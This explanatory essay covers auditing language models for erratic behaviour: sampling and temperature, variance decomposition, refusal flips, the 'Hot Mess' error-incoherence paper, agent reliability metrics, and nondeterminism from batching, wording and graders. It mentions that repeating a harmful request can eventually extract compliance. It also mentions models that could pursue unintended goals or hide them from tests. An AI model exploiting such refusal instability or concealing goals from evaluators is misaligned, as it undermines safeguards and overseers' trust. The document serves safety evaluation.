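# Auditing where an AI model behaves erratically rather than where it is wrong on average

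## What it means for a model to be erratic

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. Most of these differences are harmless, since two answers can give the same advice in different words. Sometimes the substance changes, as when a model refuses a dangerous request once and helps with it the next time, or gives two different doses for the same patient. A model is erratic on an input when repeated runs on that input produce outcomes that differ in ways that matter. Evaluators usually report averages, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses. An audit for erratic behaviour looks for the kinds of input on which the outcome varies, which can differ a great deal between two models with the same average.

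### How a model samples an answer

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts the next step. A run is one complete answer to one prompt (the input text), and a repeat is another run on the same prompt.

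A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each token the model draws. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a model at temperature 1 opens its answer with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at temperature 2 about 60 to 40. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, so every answer opens with "Sorry". An early token can matter a lot, because an answer that opens with "Sorry" will probably go on to decline the request. Models that write out their reasoning first may make thousands of draws before they reach a decision.

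According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, always choosing the most likely token produces boring, repetitive text, so most systems sample instead. They commonly also drop the least likely tokens before sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

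The computer makes its random choices using a procedure that starts from a number called the sampling seed. The same seed should reproduce the same choices, and a new seed gives a fresh draw from the same probabilities. In practice, providers don't promise exact repetition. OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to developers who fix the seed and every other setting. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* offers a best effort but no guarantee, and Microsoft warns that some variability is still "not uncommon" with an identical seed. Fixing the seed repeats one of the possible answers, but the model is no less erratic, because users whose requests run on other seeds still get the others.

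Some current models don't offer these controls at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-k and top-p, and on the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic returns an error if a developer sets any of them to a non-default value. Testing at temperature 0 is therefore not an option there, and an outside auditor has to run the same prompts repeatedly to learn how much the answers vary. (Rewording the prompt or retraining the model are other kinds of repetition, and they bring in variation of their own.)

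### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. The boundary is not always clear, because a model can also give a little information along with warnings. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) labels answers to harmful requests as refuse, partial or comply. The grader who assigns the label can be a person or a second model, and Larsen used language models. A flip is a change of label between runs on the same prompt.

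A request can also fail without the model itself refusing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers that can block a request before the model writes anything, or stop an answer midway. They sort most blocked requests into policy areas such as cyber harm and biological harm, and benign work in those fields can also trigger them. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from cases where the model itself declines, but the developer sees both marked as refusals. An auditor who wants to know why the outcome changed should therefore record which of the two happened.

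From here on, the arithmetic needs only two outcomes, refused or not refused.

### Why most tests ask once

Safety evaluations typically give the model each harmful prompt once, as Larsen points out, and report the share of prompts refused. Tests of knowledge and skill work in much the same way. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) criticize benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for often relying on deterministic answers or one random sample per question.

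Evaluators have a decent reason to ask each question only once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The average score then varies by chance both with which questions are in the test and with which answers the model gives to them. Adding questions reduces both kinds of variation, while repeating questions reduces only the second. So an evaluator who can make 1,000 runs, has prompts to spare and wants only the average will get a more precise figure from 1,000 prompts run once each than from 100 prompts run ten times each.

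An evaluation that runs each prompt only once can't show how much the model's answers to that prompt vary. Evaluators who repeat their runs often do so to estimate the average more precisely. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot in which evaluators run 100 random questions ten times each, then choose the number of repeats beyond which the average gains little precision. The pilot data could also show which questions get inconsistent answers, but the procedure doesn't include that analysis.

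### The refusal rate of a prompt

A prompt's refusal rate, p, is the probability that the model refuses it on a run at given settings. Zhang and colleagues define the same kind of probability for correct answers and use it to score each prompt's difficulty.

If a refusal scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, the mean score over many runs is the refusal rate, p. A refusal lies 1 − p from the mean and happens with probability p, while any other answer lies p from the mean and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is 0 when the model always or never refuses, 0.09 at a refusal rate of 0.9, and highest, at 0.25, when the rate is 0.5. Twice the variance is the chance that two runs disagree, which is 18% at a refusal rate of 0.9 and 50% at 0.5.

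Evaluators can only estimate p from repeats, and a few repeats give only an imprecise estimate. A model with a refusal rate of 0.9 has about a 35% chance of refusing ten times in a row. Ten straight refusals are therefore good evidence against a rate below roughly 0.74, but weak evidence that the model always refuses.

A region is a describable set of inputs over which an auditor summarises behaviour, such as dosing questions about children. The auditor has to be able to apply the description before the model answers, so "the prompts that flipped" does not define a region. Larsen sorted 876 harmful prompts into categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs shared a label. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Keyword matching is crude and 15 prompts is a small sample, but copyright requests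 are a clear example of a region that someone could describe in advance and test further.

### Three models that each refuse 90%

Suppose we test three models on 100 harmful prompts. Model A always refuses 90 of the prompts and never refuses the other 10. Model B refuses each prompt with probability 0.9. Model C always refuses 80 and refuses each of the other 20 half the time.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
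|---|---|---|---|
| Expected refusals, one run per prompt | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Prompts with at least one compliance in ten runs | 10 | about 65 | about 20 |
| Within-prompt variance | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With one run per prompt, A scores exactly 90, B scores 90 give or take about 3, and C scores 90 give or take about 2, so a score of 90 can't tell them apart. The list of failed prompts doesn't help either, since each model fails about ten. A developer who repaired the ten prompts on A's list would have fixed everything the test could find, but one who repaired those on C's list would miss about ten other prompts that are just as unsettled.

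Running each prompt ten times shows how the models differ, even though each complies in about 100 of the 1,000 runs. Model A complies on only 10 prompts, all ten times on each. Model B complies at least once on about 65 prompts, because its chance of complying at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. Model C complies only on its 20 unsettled prompts, around five times on each.

Evaluators need to keep the result for each prompt to see whether a model is erratic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways to estimate how much a test score varies from run to run. One uses only the total score from each run, and the other uses the spread of answers to each question. In a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of a correct answer to every question, the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second.

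### Splitting the variance

The last rows of the table follow from the law of total variance, which both Miller and Wang apply to language model tests. Pick a prompt at random, run it once, and score the outcome 1 or 0. The variance of that outcome is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) over prompts + variance of p across prompts

The first part, the within-prompt variance, measures how much outcomes differ between runs on the same prompt. The second, the between-prompt variance, measures how much the refusal rate differs from one prompt to another. For C, one prompt in five has a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the within-prompt part is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. C's refusal rates average 0.9. Eighty prompts lie 0.1 above it and twenty lie 0.4 below, so the between-prompt part is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04. The between-prompt share of the total, known as the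 intraclass correlation, is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.44 for C.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the total variance depends only on the average. If the average refusal rate is 0.9, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whether the model always refuses the same 90% of prompts or refuses every prompt 90% of the time. An error bar computed from one run per prompt therefore adds no information about whether the model is erratic. Repeated runs of each prompt are needed to separate variation across prompts from variation across runs of the same prompt.

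Real tests produce similar contrasts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set is about simple tables of data, and the other is about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but their performance also varied more across the table questions. The table questions are closer to A in the example, and the logic questions are closer to B.

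Lowering the temperature can move variance from within prompts to between prompts without improving the underlying behaviour. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. The within-prompt variance is 1/6 and the between-prompt variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so the within-prompt variance disappears and the between-prompt variance triples to 1/4. Wang saw a shift of this kind when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Variation between questions dominated at temperature 0.2 and variation within questions dominated at 0.8, while the total stayed similar. Those data cover only right and wrong answers, so refusals may behave differently.

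Testing at temperature 0 can also change the measured average. If a single token determines whether model B refuses, B will refuse all 100 prompts at temperature 0. A tester would record a perfect score, but users who run the model at temperature 1 would still get a harmful answer one time in ten.

Model C is the case that an audit for erratic behaviour is meant to catch. Model A fails on the same prompts every time, so ordinary testing finds its failures. Model B is equally erratic on every prompt, so no group of prompts deserves special attention. In ten runs per prompt, though, B will by chance comply three or more times on about seven prompts, and an evaluator could mistake those for a weak spot. C's variation is concentrated in twenty prompts, a fifth of the total. Knowing this helps a developer only if those prompts share a feature that someone can describe. If they all ask for song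 lyrics, for example, the developer can write more prompts of that kind, test them repeatedly and restrict the model's use there. Otherwise, the developer can't predict which new prompts will also produce erratic behaviour.

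## Why being erratic is different from being wrong

The case for auditing where a model is erratic, in addition to how often it is wrong, depends on four premises:

1. Models with the same average can differ in how much their answers vary between runs.
2. The difference matters to the people who use or oversee the models.
3. The variation is uneven, so that some kinds of input are much worse than others.
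4. An auditor can find those inputs and describe them in advance.

The three-model example showed that models with equal averages can have different spreads, and results from real AI agents show that this happens in practice. Whether the variation matters is partly a question of values and depends on what people use the model for. The premises about unevenness and location could be true of one model and false of another, so they can only be settled by measuring each model.

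### Bias and variance

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg. One model always recommends 120 mg. Another recommends 80 mg on half of its runs and 120 mg on the other half. Both are off by 20 mg every time, so any measure of the average size of the errors gives them the same score. But a doctor who knows the first model's bias can subtract 20 mg from its answers, while no fixed adjustment corrects the second.

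Statisticians describe this difference by splitting the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance is the spread of the answers around that average. Both models have an error of 400. The steady model's error is all bias, while the erratic model's is all variance because its average answer is exactly right.

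The split also works when an answer is scored as right (1) or wrong (0). If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, its average score is 1 − p below a perfect score, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), as it was for refusals, and the two add up to 1 − p, the error rate.

### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models. They wanted to know whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal at all. They treat consistent failure as bias and messy failure as variance. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

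error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way, and 1 if the average answer is right and all the error is scatter.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that are well behind today's best. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. Each question was generally run at least 30 times. The science and knowledge questions were run three times with each of ten sets of example questions at the top of the prompt, so their variance includes some effect of the prompt as well as variation between repeats.

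Their most robust result is that, for all the models, error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. It also rose with the number of actions a model took on SWE-bench. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median had substantially higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

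The results on model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The paper also cites a small survey in which one group ranked animals, people, AI models and organisations by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were often ranked as less coherent, though this is evidence about people's impressions more than about AI.

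Ensembling o4-mini on GPQA by averaging E answers to the same question cut the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If bias² and variance are both 0.04, averaging four answers lowers the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2.

### Why a higher ratio can mean a steadier model

Error-incoherence is variance as a share of bias² plus variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.04, for an error-incoherence of 0.5. Its successor has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02. The new model is both less wrong and less erratic, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.67, because bias² fell proportionally more than variance.

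The ratio is even stranger when outcomes are either right or wrong, because on a single prompt it is p(1 − p) divided by 1 − p, which equals the success rate, p. A prompt that the model gets right 99% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, while one that it gets right half the time has only 0.5, even though that is where two runs are most likely to disagree.

Hägele and colleagues explain in their blog post that they care mainly about what the errors look like, and less about how often they occur. That focus is reasonable for asking whether future failures will be accidents or the pursuit of a wrong goal. But an auditor looking for the inputs on which a model is erratic needs the variance itself rather than the ratio, because the ratio is highest on prompts where the model almost never fails.

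### Criticisms of the paper

The paper drew a lot of criticism online, partly because its original version used the word "incoherence", which people normally use for behaviour that undermines itself. The paper's measure covers only how scattered a model's errors are. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything therefore scores as perfectly coherent, while a nearly perfect model scores as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered. The authors agreed that the word had caused confusion, and the revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

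Critics also thought the paper drew conclusions its experiments could not support. Its abstract predicts that AIs will "sometimes cause industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This forecast is about far more capable systems, but the evidence for it comes from exam questions, coding tasks and toy models. One critic added that the paper selectively emphasized the cases where error-incoherence rose with model size, when in most of the comparisons it stayed level or fell.

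The authors accepted that they had overstated some implications and toned down the blog post, which now reports "an inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence. They defended the general approach, arguing that trends measured in small systems often extend to much larger ones. Another objection was that the paper ignores models that hide their goals. The authors replied that such a model would consistently bring about an unintended outcome, which counts as bias. That follows from the definition of bias, but a test can only measure this bias if the model shows the behaviour during the test.

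The result about reasoning length has its own problems, but it was not a foregone conclusion that variance would make up more of the error as reasoning got longer. One commenter called the result trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so more of the error will come from variance. But on a single right-or-wrong question, a lower success rate means that a smaller share of the error comes from variance.

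A stronger objection is that the question itself may explain why longer runs vary more than shorter ones. A short argument may be able to support only one of the answer options, while longer arguments can make several look plausible, so longer runs would vary more whichever model was answering. The experiment can't rule this out. It shows that longer runs on the same question vary more, which is useful to an auditor, but not that long reasoning is the cause.

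Another critic argued that the measure combines failures with different causes. During a long task, a model may lose track of an instruction it read at the start, fail to look up a fact that would have revealed a danger, or make a bad choice despite having all the relevant information. The critic suggested experiments to separate these. If repeating the instruction just before the decision fixes the behaviour, the model had lost track of it. If adding a prompt or tool for requesting more information fixes it, the model had failed to look up the fact. Any remaining failures would be bad choices. These experiments seem worth trying in an audit, because two regions with the same variance may need different repairs.

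### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured variation between runs more directly. They studied AI agents, which are models equipped with tools for taking actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. The 15 underlying models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, and on 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. (The original τ-bench set has 50 airline tasks, but earlier research had found errors in the other 24.)

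Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 if the model allowed it. The researchers computed twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to rephrased instructions and technical faults, predictability of failures from the agent's stated confidence, and safety (how often agents broke rules and how much harm resulted). Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which averages the first three groups, improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

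The metric closest to the subject here is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs on which the agent completes a task, then:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score is a rescaled version of the within-prompt variance. Subtracting it from 1 and halving the result gives the chance that two runs disagree. For a single task, the measures compare as follows:

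| True success rate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Within-prompt variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 0% | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| Outcome consistency, true value | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Outcome consistency, average from five runs | 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, which is appropriate for a measure of consistency but means that the score does not measure quality. On τ-bench, the agent on Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page succeeded on 79.5% of runs and scored 0.83, while the one on the *Claude 3 Haiku* page failed on 79.5% of runs and scored 0.76.

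Outcome consistency partly depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, its within-prompt variance can't exceed a(1 − a), so its outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². This favors very weak agents, because the minimum is 0 for an agent that is right half the time but 0.55 for one that is right 12.9% of the time. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy and one with 79.2% both score 0.84 for outcome consistency.

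Five runs per task also make agents look somewhat steadier than they are. If a task's true success rate is 0.5, all five runs agree 1/16 of the time, for a score of 1. They split four to one 5/16 of the time, for a score of 0.36, and three to two 10/16 of the time, for a score of 0.04. The average score is 0.2, although the true score is 0. In general, the average score from five independent runs is a fifth of the way from the true score to 1.

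The latest consistency scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87, or about 0.44 to 0.84 after correcting for the number of runs. With the corrected scores, two attempts at the same task disagree about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

Figures from the preprint are not comparable with these. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported scores from 30% to 75%, but their formula at the time contained an error. Princeton explains that it gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. The old figures are therefore the share of tasks with unanimous outcomes.

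The GAIA results also include real agents with similar average accuracy but different spreads. One agent has an accuracy of 30.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.73, while another has an accuracy of 33.2% and a consistency of 0.58. After the same correction, two attempts at a task disagree about 17% of the time for the first agent and 26% for the second.

The broader claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is less certain, because it depends on which metrics are averaged and how they are weighted. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also note that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly, since a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as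 going from 90% to 99%.

### Who is affected by the variation

If two models have the same average failure rate, a single typical request is equally likely to fail with either, and the expected number of failures over many requests is also the same. So there has to be some further reason to care about the spread.

Erratic behavior can be unfair. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's AI agent that, given the same request and policy, approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. Two customers in the same position then get different treatment, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

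People can also repeat a request until the model answers. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Repeating the request achieves nothing if the model always refuses it. The average refusal rate can therefore badly understate the risk of misuse by a determined user.

Erratic failures are harder for overseers to investigate. If a failure happens on 10% of runs, an engineer who repeats the prompt five times has only a 41% chance of seeing it again. Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks are much easier to manage, because developers can debug those tasks or put guardrails around them. This is true once someone has found those tasks. Until then, the same customers may lose out every time, and trying again won't help them.

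Steady errors can also be harder to notice, because a model that always recommends 120 mg never produces the disagreement between runs that would warn people who don't know the right answer. I don't conclude from any of this that erratic models are generally worse than consistently wrong ones.

The spread would matter less if models almost never failed. At 99% accuracy, two runs can disagree at most about 2% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues think reliability would stop being a separate concern for autonomous agents in high-stakes work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that current agents are on track to reach that. The threshold is a judgement, and a lower one may be fine where a person checks the output before it takes effect.

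### When variation is not a fault

Sometimes variation is what the user wants. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time, or a creative writing assistant that always tells the same story, would score very well on consistency but be nearly useless. In some games, such as rock paper scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random. A task with one correct outcome may still have several good routes to it. For example, a coding agent can write its tests before or after the main program, and Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that explores different routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles.

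An auditor can handle most of these cases by choosing carefully what to score, because the same set of runs can vary in one respect and be consistent in another. If the request is for a crime story, the plot should be free to vary, but the model should be consistent in whether it agrees to write the story and whether it includes working instructions for making a poison.

Questions on which experts disagree are harder. Suppose 70% of specialists would operate on a patient and 30% would wait. Two specialists picked at random would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If a model recommends surgery on 70% of its runs, two of its runs would differ equally often, and it would be odd to call each answer an error when a qualified doctor might have said the same. It is therefore useful for an auditor to compare the model's disagreement rate with the experts' rate. A 42% disagreement rate between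 runs is much more worrying when specialists all give the same answer.

Even so, the patient has a reason to object, because the model's choice of treatment depends on chance and a patient who sees only one answer cannot know that. A better model would say on every run that specialists disagree, and explain what the choice depends on. Scoring whether the answer mentions the disagreement, as well as which option it favours, would distinguish a model that reports a real controversy from one that picks a side at random.

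## Where the variation comes from

An auditor who calls a model erratic has to say what they repeated. They could send the same prompt again, reword it, send it when the provider's servers are busier, or have a saved answer graded again. Any of these can change the recorded outcome, and a model that is steady under one kind of repetition may be erratic under another.

### Random word choice

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often sampling changes a decision. Their AI agent took invented patients through triage, tests, prescribing and paperwork. They ran each of 16 cases ten times at the model's default settings. Across six yes-or-no decisions, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The disagreement rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the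 model had no criteria.

The researchers then set the temperature to 0 on other models. Three of the four they ran locally made the same decisions in all five runs, and the fourth disagreed with itself 89% less often. Sampling therefore seems to cause most of the disagreement in those models. Larsen found a similar effect in tests on harmful requests, where one small model's flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

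Auditors can't always tell whether they have switched sampling off. OpenAI's own interface rejects a request that sets a temperature the model doesn't support. But *Wrong and More Confident*, a 2026 experiment with exam questions, reports that such a request to GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned a normal answer with no error. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model warns that the temperature setting has no effect. An auditor could record "temperature 0" in good faith and still be measuring sampled answers.

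### The serving system

Even at temperature 0, where a model should write the same answer every time, its answers often vary because of how computers add. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. If it keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

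A model's score for each token is computed from an enormous number of such additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why their order changes. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums in the way that is fastest for a batch of that size. The size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same results, but a single user has no control over the other requests.

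The resulting differences are tiny, and at temperature 0 they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in 8. Both are correct, so this difference would not count as erratic behaviour. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

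In other tests, the answers themselves changed. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs, which understates how much the answers to individual questions varied. In college mathematics, GPT-4o had a median accuracy of 69%, but it gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the questions. It got 88% of the questions right at least once and 44% right every time.

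These models are old now, and Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because they couldn't see inside the providers' systems. But Llama-3-8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, which fits the batching explanation.

Hardware and number formats also cause variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

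The individual answers were less stable than those scores. More than 90% of this model's MATH500 answers differed somewhere in the text between set-ups, compared with 2.2% when the computer used 32-bit numbers. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two answers split at a word where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave both about 46.6%, with "have" slightly ahead. Reasoning models write long texts with many such near-ties, and one different token can change the rest of the argument.

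Providers could remove most of this variation, but their models would run more slowly. Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with the improved fixed-order version. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that even this kind of software gives matching results only between chips of the same type. Rounding also affects sampled answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws, and that the shifts are smallest where the probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. A fixed seed can therefore still select a different token.

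In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested directly whether batching changes refusals by comparing the labels of the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. In the first experiment, on three small open models, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and labels on capability questions (such as knowledge and reasoning tests) changed in 0.14%. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused both times in different words. The corrected safety rate is about 0.16%, close to the capability rate.

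A larger comparison of 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels. Changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse. Flip rates ranged from 0 to 2.39% across the models. Kadadekar then reran 55 suspect cases from the first experiment. Standard software produced 22 flips and software that fixes the order of addition produced none, which is good evidence that the order of addition caused the flips on that set-up.

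The correction to 0.16% depends on a single reviewer, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the rate is far below the 8.7% that Bellibatlu and colleagues found with default sampling. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but an auditor with limited time should probably examine sampling first.

### The wording of the prompt

A reworded request is a new prompt with its own refusal rate. Suppose a model always refuses one wording and always complies with another. Repeating either wording shows no variation, but two users who want the same thing get opposite results if one uses the first wording and the other uses the second.

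Usually the difference is smaller, and then flips are a poor way to find it. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive a formula for patient descriptions that differ in one detail, such as race, and the same algebra applies to any rewording. If two wordings have refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that one run of each disagrees is:

½[2p₁(1 − p₁) + 2p₂(1 − p₂)] + (p₁ − p₂)²

The first part is the average disagreement between repeats of the same wording, and only the second comes from the rewording. If the model refuses 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other, repeats disagree 18% and 32% of the time, an average of 25%. A run of one wording disagrees with a run of the other 26% of the time. The rewording doubles the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 20% but adds only one percentage point to the flips. Comparing the two refusal rates over many runs or prompts would reveal the change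 much more easily.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured prompts and repeats together. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each version on each model. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted them. The variance split as follows:

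| Source | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeats | 11% | 34% |

The same answers look mostly steady between repeats on one outcome and quite unsteady on the other, so an auditor has to choose the outcome before asking where the variation comes from. The 36% also overstates the effect of rewording alone, because five of the ten prompts added substantive content, such as an example or a creative persona, and only four made minor changes, such as typos or a different order.

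*Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to wording, runs each version only once. Its estimate of the variation due to wording therefore includes some chance variation, and the paper treats the estimate as an upper bound.

Auditors also have to judge which wordings count as the same request. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried several prompts on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four of them. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt, which makes sense for measuring knowledge. An auditor studying what happens to real users might keep it, since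 they often leave out instructions.

### The grader

A language model that grades answers is also subject to sampling and rounding, so it can give the same answer different labels. Suppose a model refuses every time, but its grader mislabels a random 5% of refusals as compliance. Two runs will then get different labels 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), making the model look erratic to the auditor even though it always refuses.

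*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found this kind of problem in a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool never set a temperature for its grader, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On items near the pass mark, identical runs gave different verdicts, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped. Tamba chose borderline items, so these figures are weak evidence of how often graders flip on ordinary ones.

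*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two small OpenAI graders at temperatures 1 and 0. At temperature 0, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other, which still had a 50% flip rate on one question. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature 0. Its verdicts on the same pair of answers disagreed 6.4% of the time on average. All the disagreement came from ten of the prompts, and the overall winner was the same in every run. A grader can therefore be good enough to rank models but too noisy to determine which prompts are unstable.

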